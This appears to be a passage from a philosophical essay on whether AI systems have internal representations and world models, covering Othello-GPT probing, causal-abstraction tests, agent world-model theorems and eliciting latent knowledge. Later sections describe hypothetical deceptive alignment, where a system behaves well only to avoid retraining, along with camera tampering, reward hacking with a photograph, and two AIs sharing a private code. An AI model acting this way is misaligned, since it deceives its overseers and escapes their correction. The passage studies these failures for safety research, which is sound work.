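Nanda and colleagues also found that the network has ways to find legal moves other than using its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one at which all 64 squares were right, and more often towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors. So the network doesn't choose every move by first updating its board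 and then using it, which is the sequence *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives in its account of earlier findings.

The board is also less reliable than the first papers suggested. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, cite work by Vafa and others which found it fragile, especially in telling apart boards that allow the same next moves. They propose an explanation. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so a network trained to predict the next move gains nothing at that moment by tracking them. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can still produce a feature:

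1. *Direct learning*: the feature helps to predict the next move.
2. *Pre-caching*: the feature helps to predict a later move, since later steps can look back at it.
3. *Circuit sharing*: the network uses the same machinery at every step, so a feature that is useful at one step also appears at others.

They retraced the network's training to estimate how much each source had contributed. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the 95 per cent confidence interval for direct learning was −4.7 to 2.7, so it may have contributed nothing. Pre-caching contributed a little (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing more (2.9 to 9.9). The total was roughly half that for squares that did affect the next move, and probes were less accurate on the squares that didn't.

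### Published criteria

Yetman offers four conditions which are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature, without claiming that they are necessary:

1. *Information*: the mutual information between the state and the feature is above zero.
2. *Exploitability*: the system can use that information in a way that fits the content. A map of Toronto that someone can only use to soak up spilled milk fails this condition.
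3. *Behaviour*: using the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives minor changes in the circumstances.
4. *Role*: the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The map carries information about the ink at the printing works too, but its owner does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

The first condition excludes almost nothing, so the other three have to rule out most cases of mere correlation. The Othello experiments are relevant to those three.

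| Experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Legal moves after an opening missing from training | Robust behaviour, but not how the network produces it |
| Nonlinear probe for black and white | Information; exploitability is doubtful |
| Linear probe for "mine" and "yours" | Information and exploitability |
| Changing one square | Behaviour and role |
| Changing to a board that no game can reach | Behaviour and role, outside the training data |

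Yetman favours linear probes because, if a simple probe can extract the information, the rest of the network should be able to as well. Good performance on a task isn't enough to show that a network represents a feature. A driver who finds an unfamiliar school may have a map, but may also have tried every road, or may happen to prefer right turns in a town where right turns lead there. An experiment can also miss a representation. If changing a state makes no difference, another part of the network may be producing the same result, as the Othello network's second route could do late in a game.

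Watt's governor seems to meet Yetman's four conditions for representation, because its valve uses the angle of the arms to keep the engine's speed steady. Shea considered the governor a borderline case at best, so anyone who wants a stricter notion will need further conditions.

They also leave out error. In 2023 Harding proposed similar criteria for language models but added that the state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. Yetman rejects this addition, partly because a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways. The example shows that an inaccurate representation can lead to success. It doesn't show that a representation can be incapable of error, because the map is still wrong about the side streets.

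A probe can also find the wrong feature. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA. Accuracy on six sets of statements ranged from 72 to 97 per cent, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. They concluded that the probes had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. But a state that tracks only the colour of apples also carries indirect information about their ripeness. To tell whether a probe has found a feature or only a correlate, researchers need to test it on cases where one is present without the other, as the negated statements did.

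Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed standards for whether a language model has beliefs. As Yetman describes them, the state must carry information about truth in particular and meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state that marked both a statement and its negation as true would probably not be coherent, even if it scored well on the original statements. The use condition requires the model to tend to use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. Yetman considers this condition less specific than Yetman's own conditions of behaviour and role, but the other requirements are more specific than Yetman's because they concern belief and not representation in general.

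### Matching any network to any algorithm

To test what a network represents by changing its state, one must decide which part of the activations stands for what. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls this an *alignment*. An alignment assigns each variable in a proposed algorithm a set of numbers in the network and a function that turns those numbers into a value of the variable. If matching changes to the network and the algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

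Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to somebody. The network should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on a second sentence, in which the giver was named first. They take the activations they think encode the giver's position and copy them into the run on the first sentence. If those activations do encode the position, the network should now output "Kristi". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

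Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is trivial if the alignment can be as complicated as we like. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that each layer has, for every possible output, some state that produces it. (The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's variables, and that it solves the task.)

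These two assumptions make the result plausible. If every input leaves a different state, a sufficiently complicated function can map each state to the value the algorithm's variable would have had for that input. When researchers swap in a new value, the function can map it to a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The alignment then does the computing, much as Thobani's grouping of the rock's states depended on already knowing the waves.

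The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the sentences about giving, and only the larger models learned the task. With a flexible enough nonlinear alignment, the simple algorithm matched all of the models perfectly before training, when their parameters were still random. So even perfect accuracy on these swaps may give no information about what a network has learned.

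An obvious response is to allow only linear alignments. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete. The most flexible alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear alignments but say they can't justify that formally. There is strong evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly, and a linear test could miss those. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even a linear alignment can learn part of the task.

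Another reply is to test the alignment on new material. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, and building it takes complete knowledge of the network. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. But alignments did work on unseen sentences that used familiar names, so the new material has to differ from the training material in a relevant way.

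A third reply is to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity, much as Ruffini's measure of shared information penalises a complicated pairing of states. But researchers have not agreed on how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and those who use probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

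The best evidence that a network represents a feature is that researchers can change the network's activations, using a simple mapping between them and the feature, and correctly predict the effect. The effect should appear on inputs unlike those used to find the mapping, and the same method should fail on an untrained copy of the network. A probe for the feature should also do better than a baseline computed from the input. Harding adds a useful check, that probes for other features give the same answers after the change. If they don't, the change may have worked by altering something else.

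By these standards, the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is good. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's record of a square by adding a single direction to its activations, and Li and colleagues' interventions produced the expected moves even on boards that no game could reach. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) explains that "world model" in this debate means a representation or mapping of the world, ideally one that preserves its structure. Othello-GPT partly meets this definition, since its record of the board guides its predictions but is weaker for squares that don't affect the next move.

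These experiments don't settle when the record is false. After researchers flip a disc in its record, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. We could say that it now misrepresents the board, or that it is playing correctly on a different board. If we accept training as a form of selection, we have a reason to prefer the first description. Training kept the adjustments that led to legal moves in the real game, so the record's function is to match the real board. For a square that doesn't affect the next move, the function would be more like that of the octopus's new pattern. The record of that square exists mainly because the machinery that produces it was useful at other points in the game.

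## Does competence at many goals imply a world model, and in which sense?

Othello-GPT keeps a record of where the discs are now. But in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, a world model usually means a way of predicting what will follow each action. The term also has looser uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the predictive sense. It proves that if an agent is good at enough goals, anyone who can question it can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

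### Betting on a sticky door

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). A world model here is any approximation to these probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The definition applies to any agent that doesn't choose at random, however it was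 designed or trained.

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an outsider wants to discover this figure from the robot's choices. He asks the robot to press either a red or a green button, then push the door on ten separate occasions. If it presses red, it meets its goal when the door opens at most k times. If it presses green, it meets its goal when the door opens more than k times. The robot can't make the door open more or less often, so its choice of button is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

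| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k (green) | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The outsider repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. The best possible robot first presses red when k is 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The goal has depth 21 because it consists of one button press and ten rounds, each with a push on the door and a result.

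A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value of k. If δ is 0.5, it can make the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then press either button when k is 6 or 7, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, the error for a transition with probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, this gives:

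| Depth of goals | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if it does so on very deep goals. Rare transitions are an exception. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error can be as large as about 0.003 at depth 201 with δ = 0.1, so the agent might act as if the transition never happens.

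*Myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next step, are another exception. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such goals regardless of the value of a given transition probability, so nobody can infer that probability from its choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none was competent in the theorem's sense. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

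### Knowing what causes what

The robot can bet correctly on the door without knowing why it sticks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already considered what an agent must know to cope when its environment changes. In its setting, variables affect one another through a network of causes, and the agent makes a single decision whose payoff depends on some of them. Someone then interferes with the variables, for example by fixing or shifting their values, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent still does nearly as well as possible after every such change, the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the payoff can be worked out approximately from its decisions. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible payoff, the error in the result grows in proportion to the shortfall.

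Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients she can't examine, and she is right if she treats the sick and leaves the healthy alone. Normally a fifth of patients have the disease. She then hears that contaminated water has infected a randomly chosen share q of them. The probability that a patient is sick is now q + (1 − q) × 0.2, and she should start treating when it reaches one half, at q = 0.375. We can therefore work out the normal rate of the disease from the q at which she switches. If everyone were made to smoke, and this raised the normal rate to 0.3, she should switch at about 0.29. Making everyone cough wouldn't change when she should switch, since coughing is an effect of the disease. A doctor who switches correctly in all these cases must distinguish the disease's causes from its symptoms.

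The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers diagnosis but not a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this assumption. They also exclude a few finely balanced environments in which a cause makes no difference to the best decision. A stronger assumption is that the agent copes with interference in every variable. An agent that handles fewer changes may have only part of the causal model.

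The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their environment, but only when they face new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues point out that handling new goals takes less knowledge than coping with a changed environment. For example, if two variables change together, an agent may be able to predict both without knowing which causes the other.

### A model that an outsider can extract

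The number 0.7 needn't appear anywhere in the robot. A table with the entries "green up to k = 6, red from k = 7" would produce the same bets. The outsider gets 0.7 by posing the questions, finding the switching point and dividing by ten. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

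This is still a stronger result than the good regulator theorem, which a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy. It is also more demanding than a belief map, since an observer can often draw several for the same thermostat. The robot's bets give one estimate for the door, and that estimate must be close to the truth if the robot is competent.

The extracted model can also be wrong. If a carpenter planes the door so that it opens on 95 per cent of pushes, and the robot keeps betting as before, the extracted figure stays at 0.7. The robot is no longer competent at goals involving the door, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

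That makes it important to know whether the agent is competent. Suppose the robot wrongly switches to red at k = 3. Its bets would be perfect for a door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and an outsider who saw only the bets would credit the robot with a sound model of such a door. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves more generally that when an agent isn't competent in its real environment, someone can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Identifying particular probabilities therefore requires some outside check on the environment.

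Richens and colleagues suggest that such an agent can instead be interpreted as acting nearly optimally according to its own model. Under that assumption, their method recovers the model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which the theorem was meant to prove.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, with the new condition that δ must be below one half. This excludes a robot that tosses a coin between the two buttons. The robot always has a 50 per cent chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance, but its choices reveal nothing about the door.

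Simpler questions can also be enough. The outsider can ask the robot to bet either that the door will open r times in a row or that it will fail to open s times in a row. With our door, the chance of three openings in a row is 0.34, of four is 0.24, and of a single failure is 0.3. The best robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two answers, the outsider can tell that the door opens with a probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

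The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, or nothing at all. Even a blind robot must know how often a door opens, because its goal concerns the door itself and not what the robot sees. After placing its bet, the robot can wander and push things at random, and it will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It may win without ever finding out, so only the bet requires any knowledge of the door.

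Cifuentes concedes that an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world if the goals concerned only observations, and adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The blind robot is a good reason not to describe what the theorem proves as understanding, because the robot needs to know the odds of one bet but can be ignorant of nearly everything that happens afterwards.

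### What has to be inside the agent?

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that bet on what will follow from certain actions and have low average regret, meaning that on average they do nearly as well as possible. It concludes that such an agent has to remember differences that matter to its bets.

Suppose the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes after a dry week and 30 per cent after a wet one, and the two kinds of week are equally common. A robot that remembers both in the same way must make the same bet after each, so in half of the weeks it will win 30 per cent of its bets when it could have won 70 per cent. If such tests are common enough, a robot with low average regret must store the two kinds of week differently, much as Wentworth's weather observer needed different notes for different chances of rain.

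This puts predictive distinctions inside the agent, where a researcher could probe for them. But it doesn't require the agent to store a model it could run several steps ahead. The robot could treat "dry" and "wet" as two labels that lead to different bets.

Some alignment researchers want a theorem with a stronger conclusion. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a 2022 post by Wentworth, describes the aim as showing that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Nobody had proved this when he wrote. Alex Flint claimed in a comment that, for some agents that explicitly form a world model and search for a plan, he could construct another agent that achieves the same control without explicitly forming a world model, though it would generally need more computation. If he is right, any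 such theorem would need to assume limited computation as well as success.

### Good predictions without a map

A system can also predict very well with an incoherent model, or none. Suppose someone wanders at random along a corridor of 100 rooms, and a program has to predict which ways she can go next. She can go only one way from the end rooms and both ways from the others. A program that always answers "both ways" is correct about 99 per cent of the time, because only about 1 per cent of her visits are to end rooms. It has no information about where she is, so it would be useless for guiding her to room 30.

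Othello-GPT is far better than this program, but it has a similar weakness. Vafa and others found that it has trouble telling apart boards with the same next moves, a problem that doesn't show up in its next-move accuracy.

This evidence doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, because predicting legal moves is a different task from steering towards a chosen position many moves ahead. The corridor program resembles a myopic agent. For agents that do reach deep goals, the theorem limits how wrong the model can be about common transitions, but it allows large relative errors about rare transitions, which may matter a great deal. If the only bridge to an island closes on one day in a thousand, an agent can have an excellent overall record even if its model leaves out the closure.

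### Behaving well to protect a goal

Some AI safety researchers worry that a trained system might behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose training has left it with a goal that its trainers don't share. If it pursued that goal openly, they would notice and retrain it, and it would then stop pursuing the goal. So it does what they want until it judges that they can no longer change it. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Besides having the goal, the system has to represent:

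- its own training, as a process that changes it according to what it does;
- its overseers, including what they want and whether they can see what it is doing;
- the consequences of its acts, including that retraining would leave the goal unpursued.

Correlation can't support this argument. Training produces the network, so every trained network correlates with its training, as a tree's rings correlate with past rain. A network might also have an internal state that is high for test questions and low for ordinary requests because test questions share a format. If training rewarded careful answers in that format, the network may answer more carefully whenever the state is high, without any hidden goal or expectation of being retrained.

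The argument also needs a state that can be false. A deceptive system that mistook ordinary use for a test would keep behaving well and miss its chance to misbehave. We can't determine from the mutual information between the state and testing whether the state means "this is a test" or "this question has a certain format", and only the first would be false when the system makes this mistake.

Extractable predictions come closer, because they concern what follows from each action. In principle, an outsider could treat retraining as a state of the environment and work out from the system's bets how likely retraining is to follow a dishonest answer. But the 2025 theorem guarantees accurate predictions only about environments in which the system is competent. A system that excels at writing programs has shown competence with files and code, which tells us little about its model of its trainers.

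Retraining also fits the theorem's assumptions badly. The proof relies on goals that involve the same transition many times, so the agent must always be able to return to where it started. A system that loses its goal through retraining may be unable to return, and any later bets would come from a changed system. So the theorem can't show that general competence includes the predictions a deceptive system needs.

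Even if an outsider could extract accurate predictions about retraining from a system, those predictions might have nothing to do with why it behaves well. The system might correctly predict what its trainers would do, yet give honest answers because training had made honesty a habit. The argument requires the system to behave well *because* it predicts that misbehaving would lead to retraining. Planning provides this link, since a system that plans chooses between actions by comparing their predicted consequences. It doesn't need a separate, explicit world model to do this, as long as its choice depends on those predictions.

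Researchers could test for this dependence by changing only the system's prediction. Suppose the system reads a convincing announcement that nobody will ever retrain it, while the questions keep their usual format. A system that behaved well only to avoid retraining would now have a reason to stop, whereas one that responded only to the format would carry on as before. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a change in behaviour could have other causes and a cautious deceiver might suspect a trick.

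A learned habit is a poor substitute for planning here. Rescorla's rats learned to fear a tone after experiencing shocks, but a system can't learn to protect its goal by losing it, because it would then have nothing left to protect. It has to predict a loss it hasn't experienced. Training could also leave a hidden goal untouched in a network that merely happened to behave well. The good behaviour would then protect the goal, though the network wasn't behaving well for that purpose.

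## What must an AI system's states be about before its beliefs and goals can be read off?

To find out whether a system is behaving well only to avoid retraining, overseers have to know what its internal states are about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this difficulty in a simpler case, where the system needn't have a hidden goal and people just want to learn something it has worked out.

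### The diamond and the footage

A vault holds a diamond, with robot arms to guard it and a camera to watch it. Engineers train a network, the *predictor*, to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then looks for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Those actions might keep thieves out, but they might also swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor may have computed what would really happen in the vault in order to forecast the footage, but people can't tell this from the footage.

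The engineers therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" as input. They train it on cases where people know the answer. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* contrasts two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* answers according to whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* answers according to whether people will believe it is there, which it can predict from the forecast footage.

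| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can give reliable answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the training data can't distinguish the reporters. Mistaken labels can even make training favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and a hacked camera fools them in 20, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,980.

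This is the distality problem again, with the diamond as the distant cause and the footage as the nearer signal. Philosophers can leave the bacterium's case open, but the engineers need an answer because they built the reporter for cases where the footage doesn't match what happened to the diamond.

Theories that solve the problem for animals can favour the wrong reporter here. On Millikan's theory, a frog's state means food, rather than the light from it, because food kept frogs alive. Training kept whatever made the reporter agree with the labels, and the labels recorded what people believed. Shea's account gives the same result, since a match with people's beliefs explains the agreement with the labels directly, while a match with the diamond explains it only if we add that people were right. So the reporter's "yes" seems to mean that people would think the diamond is there. A defender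 could reply that people were trying to track the diamond and that the reporter inherits its function from them. But this makes people's intentions the standard and doesn't change which reporter the training produces.

The predictor's states are a better place to look for a representation of the diamond. In a talk whose abstract Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a video model that infers objects' positions and velocities to predict the next frame. A state that tracked the diamond could help predict footage from many angles and after many different actions. Shea attributes content because of this kind of variety, so the predictor may well have a state about the diamond even if the reporter doesn't use it.

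### Four ways to favour the truth

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, offered prizes for methods that would produce the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, several of which resemble philosophers' theories of content.

One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not somebody has hacked the camera. But a reporter could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers would then carry plenty of information about the predictor's state and still be guesses about the diamond.

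Other proposals rely on causes, as Neander's theory does. The direct translator has to read the predictor's intermediate results about events in the vault, while the human simulator needs only the forecast footage, which the predictor computes from those results. We could penalise a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations, or for using activations from which the footage can be reconstructed. But it sometimes takes fewer activations to work out what people will believe than what is true.

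A third idea is that similar events should get similar answers. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. In a series of attempts the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it rises between two frames of the camera. The direct translator gives similar answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas the human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes". We could penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's state has barely changed. But a predictor might store its description of the world as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, and then the direct translator's answers would jump.

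The last idea is to train another AI to do some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, using the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the answers help. But the two AIs could settle on a private code, as the players in a signalling game do. The reporter could pass on information through its choice of wording, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The answers would help the other AI but mislead people who read them as English.

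These counterexamples don't show that real networks would behave so badly. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a case where it would work poorly. A strategy can therefore fail the game and still work in practice. In his talk, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge in only the most "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows, would provide much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

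The predictor may also have no knowledge of the diamond to elicit. *Is ELK enough?* considers plans that undetectably replace the data from every sensor with what the sensors would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. If somebody then steals the diamond, a direct translator should answer "no" when asked whether it is still there. But the diamond no longer affects any reading, so tracking it doesn't help a predictor that learns only from readings. Othello-GPT represented squares more weakly when they didn't affect the next move, and the predictor could represent the diamond weakly for the same reason.

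### The reward and the outcome

Goals raise the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a bucket. If strawberries are the only red things nearby and the metal bucket's glint is the brightest light, the robot may have learned to fling red things at bright lights.

In reinforcement learning, a program computes a number called the reward, and training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Suppose a camera above the bucket counts strawberries and the robot's reward is the count. During training every point comes from a real strawberry, so we can describe the robot as pursuing either strawberries in the bucket or points. These two goals would favor different actions if the robot found a photograph of a full bucket and could prop it up in front of the camera.

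A frog's survival depended on the food itself, but the robot's training depended on the count and would have gone the same way if the camera had counted strawberries that weren't there. So if a goal is about whatever explains why training favoured it, the robot's goal is more plausibly about points than strawberries. But the reward often goes only to the program that adjusts the network and is never an input to the network. A robot trained this way may be unable to detect points, just as the kimu may never have detected a snorf. If so, on a theory like Neander's, the robot's states couldn't be about points.

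Experiments can distinguish between an AI system's possible goals by changing its situation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues (2022) with distinguishing two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. It can lose the ability to reach its target, or it can competently pursue the wrong target, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

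*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods in randomly generated grid worlds. The standard method, which maximizes the average score, produced agents that pursued a substitute for the intended goal. Methods designed to limit the worst *regret*, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score in the same grid, were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find.

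Suppose a prize worth 1 point lies in the top left corner of 99 out of every 100 training grids, and somewhere else in the remaining grid. An agent that always heads for the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with this agent. But on the remaining grid the agent's regret is 1, the largest possible, so a method that looks for the worst case would reject it. If the prize were in the corner of every grid available for training, both methods would accept the agent.

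Results of this kind show that the agent doesn't reliably go for the prize, but not that it has a state about the corner, because it might only have learned to move up and left. Putting a wall in its way would test this further, since an agent that represents the corner might find a way round.

Even then the theories of content would disagree. The corner-seeking agent is like the kimu that climbs towards red things. On Millikan's theory, the agent's state could mean that the prize is in the corner, which would be false in the new grid. On Neander's, the state is about the corner and is true. Neander's description is more useful for predicting where the agent will go next, because Millikan's may wrongly suggest that the agent would change course if it saw the prize.

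### Is training a kind of selection?

All this assumes that training can give functions to a network's states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows functions to come from natural selection "or by some other similar process", and *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's theory for language models because it doesn't require biological evolution.

In the forum post *Teleosemantics*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about the land, and not the reverse, because people adjust the map to fit the land, even though the mutual information between the two is symmetric. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* applies the idea to language models. Gradient descent optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people, but Demski sees no need for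 every such chain to end in evolution.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's states can refer to things in the world when it has learned only from text. They start from a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which somebody who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds only symbols defined by other symbols. They answer that text carries traces of its writers' dealings with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can refer to it because others have told them about it, and a language model could refer to things in the same way through the text it learned from.

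To represent the world, a system's states need a standard of success as well as a link to the world. A language model first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this training wouldn't penalize a probable continuation for being false. Many developers then have people rank the model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. They also conclude that a model trained only to match photographs with captions doesn't refer to the world in this way, because nothing in its training gives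 it such a function.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes supervised learning from reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system learns to produce the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, training also depends on what an output leads to, so the system learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. Butlin concludes that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. A goal seems to require a function of bringing something about, and if Butlin is right, such a function is easier to find in these systems.

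The argument about truthfulness has the same problem as the reporter. Raters reward answers they judge to be true, so a convincing falsehood earns a model the same reward as the truth. The rewards therefore explain a disposition to give answers that convince raters, and truth matters only because raters are often right. With the beavers' splash, by contrast, only real danger explains why the habit spread. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a rater who checks the facts is measuring the answer against the world, which is fair for questions that raters can check. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

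Another objection is that training involves no competition. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all of them slightly at once to reduce it. Nothing in this process resembles the rival connections in Garson's account of the developing brain. The objection matters for theories that define functions by success relative to a population, but less for Wright's idea that a thing's function is what explains why it is there, since training does keep states because of what earlier versions of them did. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that on some prominent theories learning is enough without selection.

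The objection most relevant to safety is that a system, like a diseased heart, can have a function that it doesn't perform. A system whose training rewarded honesty may have the function of telling the truth and still lie whenever nobody is checking. If functions fixed its goals, we would have to say that it aims at honesty and keeps failing, which would hide what overseers need to know. Taking functions from the designers' intentions would be worse, because a system's proper goal would then always be the one its designers had in mind.

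Demski offers an account that doesn't depend on a system's history. He distinguishes a thing that something has optimised from a thing whose structure we can predict well by supposing that it is optimised. Swampman's thoughts meet the second criterion, and so would a network whose parameters happened to equal those of a trained one. But gas particles that drifted into the shape "1+1=2" would then mean something too. He leaves the choice between the two criteria open, and networks that arise by luck matter little for AI safety. The more practical advantage of the structural criterion is that it lets us ask what the corner-seeker's structure is good at reaching now.

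### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to interpret AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. A list of active concepts isn't enough for this, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents "there is an earthquake" may believe it or have it as a goal.

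His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a program that records a system's attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, the log would list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He uses a loose notion of attitude to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. In this loose sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal.

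Chalmers doesn't commit the project to teleosemantics. He finds two kinds of principle in most theories of content. Information principles concern what correlates with a state, and use principles concern what the state goes on to do. He thinks that neither kind is likely to be enough by itself, and that nobody yet has a complete theory. A thought log can be no more determinate than the theory behind it. If an observer can interpret a thermostat as tracking either a living room or a water tank, the thermostat would get a different log under each interpretation.

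To train a probe for a proposition, researchers need to know when the proposition is true. This is easy for an Othello board and, as Chalmers says, much harder in realistic cases. The vault is one such case. Probes find belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Researchers can edit a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advises tourists to fly to Rome, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed more than a habit with words but less than a belief about the tower.

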